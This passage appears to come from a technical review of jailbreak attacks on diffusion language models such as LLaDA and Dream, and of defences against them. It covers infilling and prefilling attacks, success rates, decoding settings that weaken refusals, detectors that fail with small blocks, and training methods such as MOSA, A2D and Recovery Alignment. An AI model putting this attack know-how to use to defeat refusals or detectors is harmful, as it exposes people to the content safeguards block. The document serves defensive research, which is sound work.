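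Those gaps were random, but an attacker can choose gaps deliberately. *MaskForge* (2026) reports that its attack, which adapts to the target, had an 85% success rate against a Dream model trained this way.

### Published attacks

The best-known infilling attack is DIJA. *The Devil behind the mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% for it on Dream, counting any response without refusal keywords as a success. *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) presents PAD, another attack designed for diffusion models, with success rates of up to 97% across four models. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) shows that harmful responses from autoregressive models can be reused against diffusion models, with success rates of 61.3% to 76.5% on HarmBench.

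The percentages partly depend on how each study defines success. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, Gan and colleagues measured 60.5% for DIJA on Dream. Their own method starts from a harmful answer written by another model. An attacker's gain depends on whether the diffusion model's version is more accurate or more complete than that answer, which an attack success rate does not measure.

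Wen and colleagues attribute DIJA's success partly to the model's tendency to fill gaps consistently with the fixed text, and partly to parallel decoding, which gives the model fewer chances to reject unsafe text. Changing the order in which the gaps are filled helps little. When Jeung and colleagues made LLaDA fill them from left to right, DIJA succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 83.1% when LLaDA used its usual confidence-based order. In both cases, the network can see the fixed text to the right of a gap.

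### Who can fix text inside a response

Infilling attacks require some control over the response before the model finishes it. How much control a user has depends mainly on how the developer provides the model.

LLaDA and Dream have open weights, so people who run them on their own computers control everything the network receives, including the response. The same is true of DiffusionGemma, which Google distributes under a permissive licence. Its compressed form fits in the 18 gigabytes of memory on some consumer graphics cards. Its usual server accepts chat messages, but users can replace the server and the sampler. No provider can screen their requests or suspend their accounts.

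However, the owner of an open model can already remove its refusals in other ways. Qi and colleagues needed only six gradient steps to do this to Llama 2. Infilling is easier still, because it requires no training data and leaves the weights unchanged.

A model's design can also limit what fixed text affects. According to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, DiffusionGemma conditions each new canvas on the finished ones before it, so text fixed in one canvas can influence that canvas and later ones, but not earlier ones. LLaDA can also write in blocks, but its blocks don't provide this protection. Mo and colleagues varied the block size from 16 to 128 tokens and found little change in the harmful rates, presumably because LLaDA's blocks only control when each position is filled, while the network still reads the whole response and whatever follows it.

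Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers supply text on both sides of a gap. Inception Labs, the developer of Mercury, offers this for code. The customer sends the code before and after the cursor, and Mercury Edit 2 returns the middle. The company has separate interfaces for chat, infilling and edits, so it can apply different rules to each.

A customer of such a service has less control than the owner of an open model. Mercury's infilling interface accepts one gap per request, and the company receives all the fixed text before generation begins, so it could screen that text together with the generated middle. Checking only the middle would be a weaker safeguard, since text that looks harmless alone can complete a harmful passage. Jeung, Gan, Mo and their colleagues all tested open models, so their success rates do not show how Mercury Edit 2 would respond. *MaskForge*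 notes that DIJA depends on an infilling or editing interface, and that preventing customers from placing masks would mitigate it.

In a chat interface, the user writes only the request, and the server creates the blank response. Xie and colleagues tested how well someone limited to the request could control the response. They used an optimization method to search for additions to 100 harmful requests that would make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase. The method succeeded in 33% of cases when the phrase was meant to appear at the first token, and in 2% when it was meant to appear at the thirtieth. Asking LLaDA to put a given phrase in the middle of its answer did not work either.

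They trace this to LLaDA's tendency to fill in responses roughly from left to right, which makes the middle harder to control from the request. The search used the model's gradients, which a customer of a closed service would not have, so 2% may overstate how often such an attacker would succeed. But an attacker seldom needs an exact phrase at an exact position, and the low success rate does not rule out other ways of influencing the middle.

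Papers differ on how much protection a chat interface provides. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026), a study of another attack on the denoising process, predicts limited immediate misuse of closed models such as Gemini Diffusion. *MaskForge* argues that a chat interface alone does not fully protect a model.

Blocking infilling completely would help some models much more than others. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, the better of two attacks that work through the request alone succeeded 77.5% of the time against LLaDA, nearly as often as the infilling attack DIJA at 82.9%. Against Dream, the better of the two succeeded only 41.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for DIJA. Blocking infilling would therefore remove by far the largest weakness measured in Dream, but LLaDA would still have other serious weaknesses.

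### What differs from prefilling

Prefilling an autoregressive model is a limited form of the same attack. In the notation used for LLaDA, prefilling requires the visible set $S$ to be consecutive positions from the start of the response, whereas a masked diffusion model accepts any set of positions.

Open autoregressive models are still vulnerable to prefilling, according to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), but a company that controls the interface can stop supporting it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to developers for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer supported it by April 2026, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) by Agno, which makes software for building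 AI agents. Agno does not give a reason for the change. A company that sells code completion would lose more by withdrawing infilling, because the purpose of its product is to complete the middle of a file.

Autoregressive models can also have infilling interfaces. Mistral AI, for example, lets developers send a prompt and a suffix, and its model fills in the text between them. Autoregressive models can do this if their developers train them to read the suffix before writing the middle. A masked diffusion model doesn't need this training and can fill many gaps at once. It keeps this ability as a chat model, even after developers train it to refuse harmful requests.

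The position of the fixed text also affects whether a model can recover. An autoregressive model can still refuse after a harmful opening, and Qi and colleagues' recovery examples teach it to do so. LLaDA also often returned to a refusal soon after an agreeable opening that Xie and colleagues had fixed. If the fixed text is at the end, a refusal has to lead into words that contradict it, and LLaDA's sampler cannot revise those words. Jeung and colleagues' end-of-text token avoids this problem because it lets the model stop without making the refusal and the fixed text agree.

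## One model, many samplers: how decoding settings change safety scores

People who use a model through a chat service can usually write only the request, so attackers there have to rely on ordinary jailbreaks, which rewrite or disguise a harmful request. Researchers mostly developed these jailbreaks against autoregressive models, and some studies found that they work poorly on diffusion models. This could mean that the denoising process itself protects the model, but that is hard to establish because a safety score also depends on how the model was trained, how its sampler was set and who judged the answers.

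### Does denoising remove unsafe content?

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that generating text by diffusion makes a model harder to jailbreak. They first tested GCG, which uses a model's gradients to optimize a string of text added to the request. GCG succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA 1.5, whereas an earlier study had reported about 50% against Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model. In the intermediate steps, a compliant word such as "Sure" often appeared early and was later replaced by a refusal. *GPO-V* (2026), a study of diffusion models that also process images, describes the same pattern but found that most refusals appear immediately.

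Wang and colleagues saw the opposite in unsafe answers, where refusal words appeared early and then faded. The two observations are compatible if early predictions are unstable.

To measure the effect, He and colleagues drew sample responses at each denoising step and counted the share that contained none of 28 refusal or warning phrases. They call this share the safety distance, $D_t$, and it is zero when every sample contains such a phrase. Steps count down from $T$ to 0. They then assumed that each step multiplies the distance by at most some factor $\alpha_t$ below one, which gives

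$$D_{t-1} \le \alpha_t D_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_0 \le D_T \prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t.$$

If every factor were 0.95, 32 steps would reduce a distance of 1 to at most 0.19, and 128 steps would reduce it to about 0.001. This is the stepwise reduction effect. The bound follows from the assumption by repeated multiplication, so the argument holds only if the assumption is true.

The measured distance, averaged over 100 prompts attacked with GCG, did fall during denoising. But it might fall even if the model were not becoming safer. Early in denoising, most of the response is still masked, and if the words at those positions are sampled independently, a phrase such as "I cannot" will rarely come out intact. As more tokens are filled in, the text becomes coherent and the phrase becomes detectable. A response that was going to be a refusal from the start would therefore show the same decline. Tracking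 harmless stock phrases through the same runs would show how much of the decline comes from this increase in coherence.

He and colleagues also use the factors to explain why some attacks succeed, but this explanation is nearly circular. They estimated each $\alpha_t$ as the ratio of two successive distances. When these ratios are multiplied, the intermediate distances cancel and leave $D_0/D_T$. $D_0$ is the share of finished responses without a refusal phrase, which we would expect to be high for attacks that work.

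In one case, the safety distance also doesn't match how often the attack succeeds. ReNeLLM succeeded about equally often against LLaDA 1.5 (64%) and the original LLaDA (63%). The distance stayed high on LLaDA 1.5, as the theory predicts for a successful attack, but fell steadily on the original.

Another reason the GCG result is weak evidence is that the test removed the flexible generation order that might have been protecting LLaDA 1.5. GCG is designed for models that write from left to right, so the researchers made LLaDA 1.5 do the same.

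They also tested three attacks that only require sending requests: PAIR, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of reusable strategies. All three worked less well on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream than on GPT-4o, but many of the failures were not refusals. On HarmBench, 65% of LLaDA's responses to AutoDAN-Turbo contained no refusal phrase, but the judge rated only 8% of responses harmful, so at least 57% were neither recognizable refusals nor harmful answers. Unaltered requests produced harmful responses more often, at 22%. Perhaps the rewritten requests had drifted from their original purpose, or LLaDA could not follow them. If denoising made the attacks fail by moving unsafe text towards a refusal, more of the failures should have contained one.

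Whatever protection exists is easy to bypass. Embedding a harmful request in a larger, harmless-looking task worked for 86% of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA and for five of ten requests tried by hand against Gemini Diffusion.

### Closer comparisons

GPT-4o differs from LLaDA in size, training data and safety training, so comparing the two provides only weak evidence about diffusion. Jeung and colleagues made a better comparison by running the same attacks on two autoregressive models of similar size. One of them, Qwen2.5, belongs to the family that Dream was converted from. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

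| Model | How it writes | Plain requests | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 14.6 | 77.5 | 56.5 | 69.6 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 0.2 | 11.0 | 41.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 2.5 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Autoregressive | 5.0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |

Dream resists PAIR about as well as Qwen2.5 does, and it resists ReNeLLM slightly better. LLaDA does worse than both autoregressive models on every test. Dream and Qwen2.5 had different instruction tuning, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, the two diffusion models differ from each other far more than Dream differs from Qwen2.5, which suggests that training matters more here than whether a model generates text by diffusion or autoregressively.

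The most direct test of a sampler is to change it and leave the weights alone. Jeung and colleagues did this by running LLaDA and Dream with five rules for which position to fill next, again on 160 HarmBench requests:

| Filling order | LLaDA, PAIR | LLaDA, ReNeLLM | Dream, PAIR | Dream, ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 | 51.9 | 19.4 | 49.4 |
| Right to left | 76.9 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
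| Highest confidence first | 76.3 | 56.3 | 11.3 | 40.6 |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0 | 53.1 | 18.8 | 50.0 |
| Random | 73.1 | 58.1 | 11.3 | 11.9 |

For LLaDA, decoding order hardly matters. With 160 requests, a rate near 75% has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance could produce most of these differences. For Dream, order matters a lot, but a lower score doesn't always mean the model is safer. Dream scores near zero from right to left because it produces mostly end-of-text tokens in that order. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to Dream's origins in a model that writes left to right. They don't explain the low ReNeLLM score under random order, which may also reflect broken output.

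In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared autoregressive and diffusion sampling and drew a stronger conclusion, that the choice between them plays a central role in safety, separate from the representations a model has learned. Dream's results fit this conclusion better than LLaDA's. Li and colleagues also found that one part of the sampler, the standard remasking rule, is biased towards harmful text.

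Besides examining the models' output, Rahimi and colleagues extract internal activations at each generation step and track how the states related to refusal change. They call the resulting signal Step-Wise Refusal Internal Dynamics (SRI). In harmful generations, they found "incomplete internal recovery", in which the internal state seems to start returning to refusal but doesn't get there, with no sign of this in the text. This resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal words can rank first in a model's predictions but never be committed to the output.

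The signal is also the basis of SRI Guard, a jailbreak detector that runs during generation. Rahimi and colleagues report that it generalizes to attacks it was not built on, is competitive with the best existing detectors, and adds less than a hundredth of the computing overhead of existing defences. An internal signal like this could catch failures that a check for refusal phrases would miss, but using it requires access to the model's activations.

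### Steps, blocks, length and temperature

A diffusion model can generate a 128-token response in 128 steps, committing one token per step, or in 32 steps, committing four. Using fewer steps makes garbled text more likely, which can raise an attack success rate measured by the absence of refusal phrases but lower one measured by a judge that evaluates content. The number of steps also changes how many tokens a defence covers. A rule that checks the first eight steps, like the one Wang and colleagues propose, covers the first eight tokens committed in the slower run and the first 32 in the faster one.

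He and colleagues varied the number of steps from 16 to 64, but only for the attack that embeds requests in larger tasks, which worked at every setting. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests settings from 32 to 1,024 steps on models that an attacker has trained to show a hidden behaviour when a particular word appears. The behaviour appeared 100% of the time at every setting, while text quality improved with more steps.

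Neither test could have shown much of an effect, since both attacks already succeeded nearly all the time. A better test of the stepwise reduction effect would vary the number of denoising steps for GCG, PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo, the attacks whose results it is supposed to explain. If denoising filters out unsafe content, more steps might make these attacks less successful.

Block size made little difference to LLaDA's harmful rates in Mo and colleagues' tests, but it can greatly affect how well a defence works. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector that tracks how the model's predictions change during denoising. On 256-token responses from Dream, the detector caught 94% of PAD attacks when the whole response was one block, but only 16% when it was generated in blocks of 32. The detector was recalibrated for each setting to flag about 10% of harmless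 requests, so a stricter threshold does not explain the drop. The paper attributes it to small blocks fixing the attacker's chosen words in place before the rest of the response has taken shape. A developer who tested this detector only on single-block generation would greatly overestimate how well it works with small blocks.

Response length also affects detectors. One signal in the same study is a sum over masked positions, so it grows with response length, and a threshold set for short responses would be wrong for long ones. Dividing the sum by the number of masked positions solves this.

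Response length also affects how often attacks succeed. Jeung and colleagues found that the PAIR attack succeeded less often against LLaDA 1.5 as responses got shorter, but this pattern changed with extra training. A version with further refusal training was more vulnerable than the original model at 256 tokens, and a version fine-tuned on helpful, harmless answers was more vulnerable at 64 tokens than at 128 or 256. A test at a single length could therefore rank two training methods in the wrong order. Jeung and colleagues used 512 tokens in their main tests because attack success rates were consistently high at that length, which made the evaluation demanding.

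He et al. used 128 tokens and 32 steps, which may be one reason they found diffusion models so resistant. They measured a 33% success rate for PAIR against LLaDA on HarmBench, compared with 77.5% in Jeung et al.'s tests. However, the studies also used different numbers of prompts, and the number of searches PAIR runs can vary. Jeung et al. ran five parallel searches of three rounds each, whereas Wang et al. ran three searches of three rounds and measured 48%.

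The number of attempts can affect an attack's success rate more than the target model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each token. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of why jailbreak scores are unstable, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate by 12 to 30 points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect on models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, although individual results varied by up to 14 points. For models with 70 billion parameters, the same change raised the success rate by up to 18 points.

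These results may not carry over to diffusion models, where temperature can have a second effect. Under low-confidence remasking, the model is less likely to keep a less probable word, so changing the temperature can alter both the words it chooses and the order in which it commits to them. Jeung, He, Wang and their colleagues do not report safety scores at different temperatures. They also do not vary the number of steps or the block size for plain harmful requests, which would be the simplest way to learn whether these settings affect ordinary refusals.

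### 8.63% or 82.1%

The largest disagreement in this literature concerns DIJA, the attack that fixes text throughout the response and has the model fill the gaps. On StrongREJECT, Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 8.63% against LLaDA, while Jeung and colleagues report 82.1%. The two studies also disagree on the other benchmarks. The results from He and colleagues are close to the higher figures on JailbreakBench but fall between the two studies' figures on HarmBench.

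| Model and benchmark | Wang and colleagues | Jeung and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, StrongREJECT | 8.63 | 82.1 | – |
| LLaDA, JailbreakBench | 8 | 87.5 | 81 |
| LLaDA, HarmBench | 40.5 | 82.9 | 55 |
| Dream, StrongREJECT | 3.83 | 77.3 | – |
| Dream, JailbreakBench | 5 | 91.3 | 90 |
| Dream, HarmBench | 26.5 | 84.4 | 58 |

Differences between benchmarks cannot explain the gap, because it appears within each benchmark. The gap is also too large to be chance, since 8.63% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests is 27 and 82.1% would be about 257.

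Response length is also an unlikely explanation. Wang et al. used 128 tokens in their prefilling experiment but do not give a length for the DIJA tests. He et al. used 128 tokens throughout and still measured 81% on JailbreakBench.

The judge accounts for some of the differences. He and colleagues measured a 96% success rate for DIJA against LLaDA 1.5 on HarmBench when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, but 57% with HarmBench's classifier. A gap that large could explain why Jeung and colleagues report much higher HarmBench scores than He and colleagues. Jeung and colleagues name the attack software and the prompts in their description of the tests, but not the judge. They also do not say whether they gave the judge the text the attacker had fixed, which might look harmful whatever the model added.

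However, a lenient judge cannot explain Wang and colleagues' low scores. Llama Guard rated complete responses, and neither a second classifier nor the human raters found many more harmful ones. Llama Guard could also recognize LLaDA's unsafe answers, since it flagged nearly all of those that opened with a fixed compliant phrase.

This leaves how Wang and colleagues applied the attack. They report that 84.66% of LLaDA's responses in the StrongREJECT version of the attack followed its stock apology. They describe this as a share of the 286 safe responses, but no whole number out of 286 gives that percentage, whereas 265 out of all 313 requests does. LLaDA therefore seems to have apologized as usual in most of the attacked runs, which would be strange if the attack had filled the response with fixed text and left only gaps between the pieces.

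One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues put the attack's text into the request and left the whole response blank, so LLaDA was answering an oddly formatted request instead of completing a partly written answer. This is a guess, and their version of the attack may instead have used weaker fixed text or left a large gap at the start. Jeung and colleagues used the official DIJA code, and Wang and colleagues have released theirs, so running both versions on the same requests with the same judge could settle the question.

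### What a safety report should state

To repeat one of these tests, another researcher would need to know:

- the exact model version, the system prompt and the chat format;
- the response length, the block size, and the number of steps or the rule for stopping early;
- the remasking rule, the temperature, the random seeds and how many times each test was run;
- which prompts were used, including any subset of a benchmark;
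- the attack's code, how many attempts it had per request, and whether its text went into the request or the response;
- the judge and its instructions, and whether it saw the attacker's text along with the model's;
- how many responses were empty or garbled, counted separately from refusals.

Even a fully documented safety score applies only to the settings tested, and on an open model an attacker can choose both the settings and the attack. Mo and colleagues built an automated attack that starts from three response lengths and six filling orders, then searches for up to 20 rounds using a second language model. It got harmful responses to 98% to 100% of the requests in its safety tests on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, LLaDA MoE and Dream. The search changes more than the sampler, so the result does not show how much the settings contributed. But in the same researchers' tests with standard fixed text,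 Dream's harmful rate, averaged over filling orders, was 27% or lower.

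## MOSA, A2D and Recovery Alignment: refusal training for any-order generation

Infilling attacks exploit a gap in refusal training, since the model has not been trained to refuse when its response already contains harmful text. Changing the sampler does not fix this gap, and three research groups have tried to close it with further training. MOSA trains a model to put a refusal in the middle of its response. A2D trains it to end the text wherever a harmful answer has blanks, and Recovery Alignment trains it to finish a partly harmful answer safely. All three start from existing chat models and use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

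### MOSA: a refusal in the middle of the response

In an autoregressive model, attackers and defenders both try to control the first few words of the response. Xie and colleagues argue that diffusion models give defenders an advantage. In their tests, fixing text in the middle of LLaDA's response did more damage than fixing it at the start, but an attacker who could only write the request almost never controlled the middle. Developers can use training to change the model's predictions at any position.

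LLaDA tends to write roughly from left to right, which makes the middle of a response hard to control. Xie and colleagues measured this tendency by having LLaDA write 128-token responses in 32 steps and recording the average position of the tokens it committed at each step. The average rose almost in a straight line for both harmless and harmful requests. Dream showed the same tendency, as did MMaDA, a diffusion model that handles both text and images.

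MOSA, short for Middle-tOken Safety Alignment, rewards the model for predicting a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. Each training step uses one sentence from a list of refusals and one from a list of harmful continuations. The score of a sentence $s$ is its log-probability at the best place in that window:

$$\text{score}(s) = \max_k \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} \log p_\theta(s_j \text{ at position } k+j-1), \qquad R = \text{score}(s_{\text{safe}}) - \text{score}(s_{\text{harmful}}).$$

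The training maximizes $R$ minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. The reward levelled off at about 15 to 18 within 500 steps. A difference of 15 in natural logarithms means the model gives the refusal about three million times the probability of the harmful sentence. Xie and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, although the reward depends on the probabilities of prepared sentences rather than the quality of a finished response.

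Every refusal on the list finishes with an end-of-text token, so if an attack gets the model to comply in its opening words, the response should stop soon afterwards.

Xie and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, which includes questions rewritten with common jailbreak methods. Training took about 12 minutes on two A100 chips. For comparison, they trained a second model the same way but rewarded refusals at the start of the response.

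They tested eight attacks that work through the request alone, using harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench. By their own judge, the attacks succeeded 64% to 80% of the time against the original LLaDA, 22% to 36% against the model trained on openings, and 4% to 15% against the MOSA model. On Dream, MOSA reduced the rates to between 3% and 13%. MOSA and the training on openings used the same questions, so the data alone cannot explain why MOSA did better.

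MOSA did worst against Avatar and Speakeasy, two attacks that disguise the purpose of a request. In some of its successful defenses, the response began by complying, had a refusal in the middle, and was incoherent after that.

The training only slightly lowered LLaDA's scores on ordinary tasks, from 69.8 to 68.3 on school mathematics, from 66.4 to 65.9 on general knowledge and from 32.8 to 30.4 on programming.

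### Does the defender's advantage survive infilling?

The argument for MOSA assumes an attacker who can only send requests. But the evidence that the middle of the response matters came from writing text directly into it, as an infilling attacker does. Such an attacker can fill positions 20 to 60 before the model can put a refusal there. Xie and colleagues did not repeat their fixed-text experiment on the MOSA model.

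Yamabe and Sakuma tested MOSA against infilling attacks, using their own implementation on LLaDA. The success rate of the infilling attack DIJA fell only from 92.0% to 86.7%. PAD's, which fixes less text, fell from 67.3% to 32.3%. They attribute the weak result to MOSA always training from a fully masked response, which leaves the gap in refusal training open.

However, they trained their version on pairs of better and worse answers instead of the original's SORRY-Bench questions, and their description does not mention the refusals that finish with an end-of-text token. The original model might have resisted DIJA somewhat better.

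It is also unclear whether the middle is the best place for a refusal. When Wang and colleagues fixed a refusing phrase in the base version of LLaDA, it worked best at the start. But they guaranteed that the phrase would be there, whereas in Xie and colleagues' tests the attacker was trying to replace the opening. A refusal may work best at the start if it survives, but be more likely to survive in the middle.

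### A2D: ending the text wherever harm appears

A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) changes only the target tokens in ordinary masked training. Jeung and colleagues mask a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and train the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position.

For the invented model from earlier that must decline all requests for recipes, a training case might be "Whisk □ eggs with □ sugar". The correct prediction for both blanks would be the end-of-text token, even though the missing words are harmless on their own. Jeung and colleagues call this token-level alignment, but the label applies to the whole answer, so every blank in a harmful answer has the same target.

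For safe answers and refusals of harmful requests, the model has to restore the original words as usual. Without these examples, it could satisfy the training objective by ending every text.

The method covers any order and any step because of how it chooses the masks. The share of masked tokens, $\lambda$, is drawn almost evenly between 0 and 1. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the probability that a particular set of $k$ tokens stays visible is therefore approximately

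$$\int_0^1 (1-\lambda)^k \lambda^{L-k}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}.$$

During training, every number of visible tokens is equally likely, and so is every arrangement of a given number. In an eight-token answer, the chance that exactly the first three tokens are visible is 1 in 504, the same as for tokens 2, 5 and 7. Training therefore prepares the model both for a left-to-right sampler, which would reach the first arrangement after three steps, and for a sampler that reaches the second by filling in tokens in some other order.

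A long answer has far more arrangements than any training run can include, so the model has to generalize from the ones it was trained on. An attacker can look for arrangements where the model generalizes badly. This may be how the adaptive attack *MaskForge* defeated a Dream model trained with A2D.

Jeung and colleagues trained LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream on examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They give the number of examples as 30,000 in their main description but 3,021 in their detailed account, which lists 1,733 harmful answers and 1,288 examples to preserve. They tested the models on 160 HarmBench requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after training.

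| Model | Plain requests | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6 → 2.1 | 77.5 → 12.3 | 56.5 → 16.7 | 69.6 → 1.9 | 82.9 → 1.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 12.7 → 5.0 | 70.6 → 11.3 | 58.3 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 3.8 | 82.7 → 3.5 |
| Dream | 0.2 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 3.8 | 41.5 → 9.4 | 64.0 → 0.0 | 84.4 → 0.0 |

The largest improvements are against prefilling and DIJA, the attacks that write into the response. DIJA's success rate stayed at or below 1.3% on LLaDA, and at zero on Dream, under all five filling orders that Jeung and colleagues tried. But PAIR, which only rewrites the request, succeeded 8.8% of the time on LLaDA when the model wrote from right to left and 22.5% when it wrote from left to right.

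In a harsher test, the models received a harmful answer with one sentence missing. All three A2D models almost never filled it in, while every other training method tested on Dream failed more than 60% of the time.

General ability changed little. LLaDA's average fell from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics and rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on coding. Using the end-of-text token as the stop signal appears to help preserve general ability, because LLaDA already produces long runs of that token to pad short answers. When the researchers used an ordinary word or an unused symbol instead, LLaDA scored between 55.3 and 60.5 on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.2.

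The idea also works for autoregressive models. In a simple version, the model learned to end the text after a harmful opening, much as Qi and colleagues' recovery examples taught a model to switch to a refusal. Prefilling attacks had succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 46.3% on Llama 3.1, and both rates fell to zero. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 barely changed, from 11.9% to 11.3%.

### The stop signal as a monitor

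Because an A2D model has learned to predict the end-of-text token when it sees harmful content, the probability of that token can also serve as a warning. Jeung and colleagues describe the model as having learned a classifier. For a partly filled context $c$,

$$p_\theta(\text{end of text} \mid c) \approx q(\text{harmful} \mid c),$$

where $q$ is the classifier's estimate. Reading this number requires no second model and no extra denoising steps.

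In one of the paper's examples, a disguised request got the model to open with a compliant sentence. The probability of the end-of-text token then rose sharply, and the model filled the rest of the response with that token. The paper gives no error rates for warnings that appear partway through a response.

They did test a check that runs at the first step and stops generation if the end-of-text probability at the leftmost masked position exceeds a threshold. The position matters because a harmless one-word reply also has end-of-text tokens after its first word.

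With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 finished 520 harmful AdvBench requests six times as fast, and the check stopped 1.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A threshold of 0.8 made the model 19.3 times as fast but stopped more safe prompts. The speedup is large because, without the check, a diffusion model may run all its denoising steps just to produce end-of-text tokens. If every request that passed the check took the full time, these speedups would mean that the check stopped about 83% of the harmful requests at 0.9 and 95% at 0.8.

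The speedup does not apply to ordinary requests, which still need all their steps. When the response starts blank, the first-step check can use only the request, so it works like a filter on incoming messages. A disguised request could pass this check and trigger the stop signal only later.

### The priming vulnerability

When a few compliant tokens appear partway through denoising, the rest of the response tends to become harmful. Yamabe and Sakuma call this priming vulnerability. They measured it with the replacement test described earlier, which leaves a few tokens of a harmful answer in the response. LLaDA 1.5 was almost as vulnerable as LLaDA. It responded harmfully 14.7% of the time after one such token and 87.3% after about 16. MMaDA had so little safety training that it answered 79.7% of the requests harmfully without any attack.

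With one token of the harmful answer left in place, LLaDA still responded safely more than four times out of five. The sampler chose that token at random, so it was not necessarily an affirmative word. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it describes a single affirmative token steering the entire generation towards harm.

In a smaller test of which words have the most influence, Yamabe and Sakuma put single words in the middle of LLaDA's blank response to one harmful request and measured the probability of common refusal phrases. Words that suggest a sequence of steps, such as "Finally", lowered that probability substantially. Some unrelated words, including "mountain", also lowered it, while words about the harmful subject had no consistent effect.

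This fits the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, since refusals often name the harmful subject but seldom contain "Finally". The test used a single request, so it can only suggest this explanation.

The vulnerability also helps attackers who control only the request. The optimization attack GCG uses the probability of a harmful answer, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a diffusion model. Yamabe and Sakuma replaced it with the probability from the first denoising step alone. This raised the attack's success rate on LLaDA from 20% to 58% and cut its running time to about a twentieth.

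They justify the shortcut with a lower bound,

$$\log p(r) \ge \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_1(r),$$

where $p(r)$ is the probability of producing the answer $r$ over all $T$ steps, and $\pi_1(r)$ is the probability that the first prediction gives it. The factor $1/T$ must be a mistake. Consider a model that picks each of 128 tokens evenly from a vocabulary of $V$ words, in 128 steps. It satisfies the theorem's assumption, and both $p(r)$ and $\pi_1(r)$ equal $V^{-128}$. The bound would then require every answer to have a probability of at least $1/V$, and the total over all answers would be far above one.

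The bound holds without the factor for a sampler that fills in one token at a time in random order, if tokens get no harder to predict, on average, as others are filled in. The mistake does not affect the measured success rates, because a positive constant factor does not change which additions to the request score best.

### Recovery Alignment: finishing a bad start safely

Recovery Alignment trains on the same contaminated states. It takes a harmful answer, leaves about $t$ of its tokens visible and masks the others. The model then completes the response, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. The GRPO algorithm compares six completions at a time and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

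With this method, the model has to find a way to make the visible words part of a safe response, whereas A2D gives it a correct answer to copy.

More visible tokens make the task harder, so $t$ grows during training:

$$t = \left\lfloor t_{\min} + \frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max}-t_{\min}) \right\rfloor,$$

where $s$ is the current training step and $S$ is the total, 2,500. This gradual schedule worked better than choosing $t$ at random or keeping it at the maximum. When the maximum was too high, the model learned to produce meaningless text.

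Yamabe and Sakuma trained LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA on about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, which took about 16 hours per model on four GPUs. They also trained versions with the same reward but started every response fully masked. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. The Crescendo attack builds up to a harmful request over several turns of conversation.

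| Attack | LLaDA, original | LLaDA, trained from blank responses | LLaDA, Recovery Alignment | LLaDA 1.5, Recovery Alignment | MMaDA, Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 harmful token | 17.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| About 4 tokens | 44.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 13.0 |
| About 16 tokens | 88.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 34.3 |
| About 32 tokens | 96.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 | 43.0 | 79.3 |
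| DIJA | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| First-step GCG | 58.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 | 15.0 | 45.7 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 46.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 81.7 |
| Crescendo | 81.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 55.3 |

The best evidence for the coverage argument comes from comparing the second and third columns of results, where the main difference is the starting state used in training. With about 16 harmful tokens in place, training from blank responses left LLaDA's rate at 76.7%, while training from contaminated responses reduced it to 8.3%.

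Recovery becomes much harder when about 32 tokens, a quarter of the response, are harmful, because a safe answer has to include all of them and still make sense.

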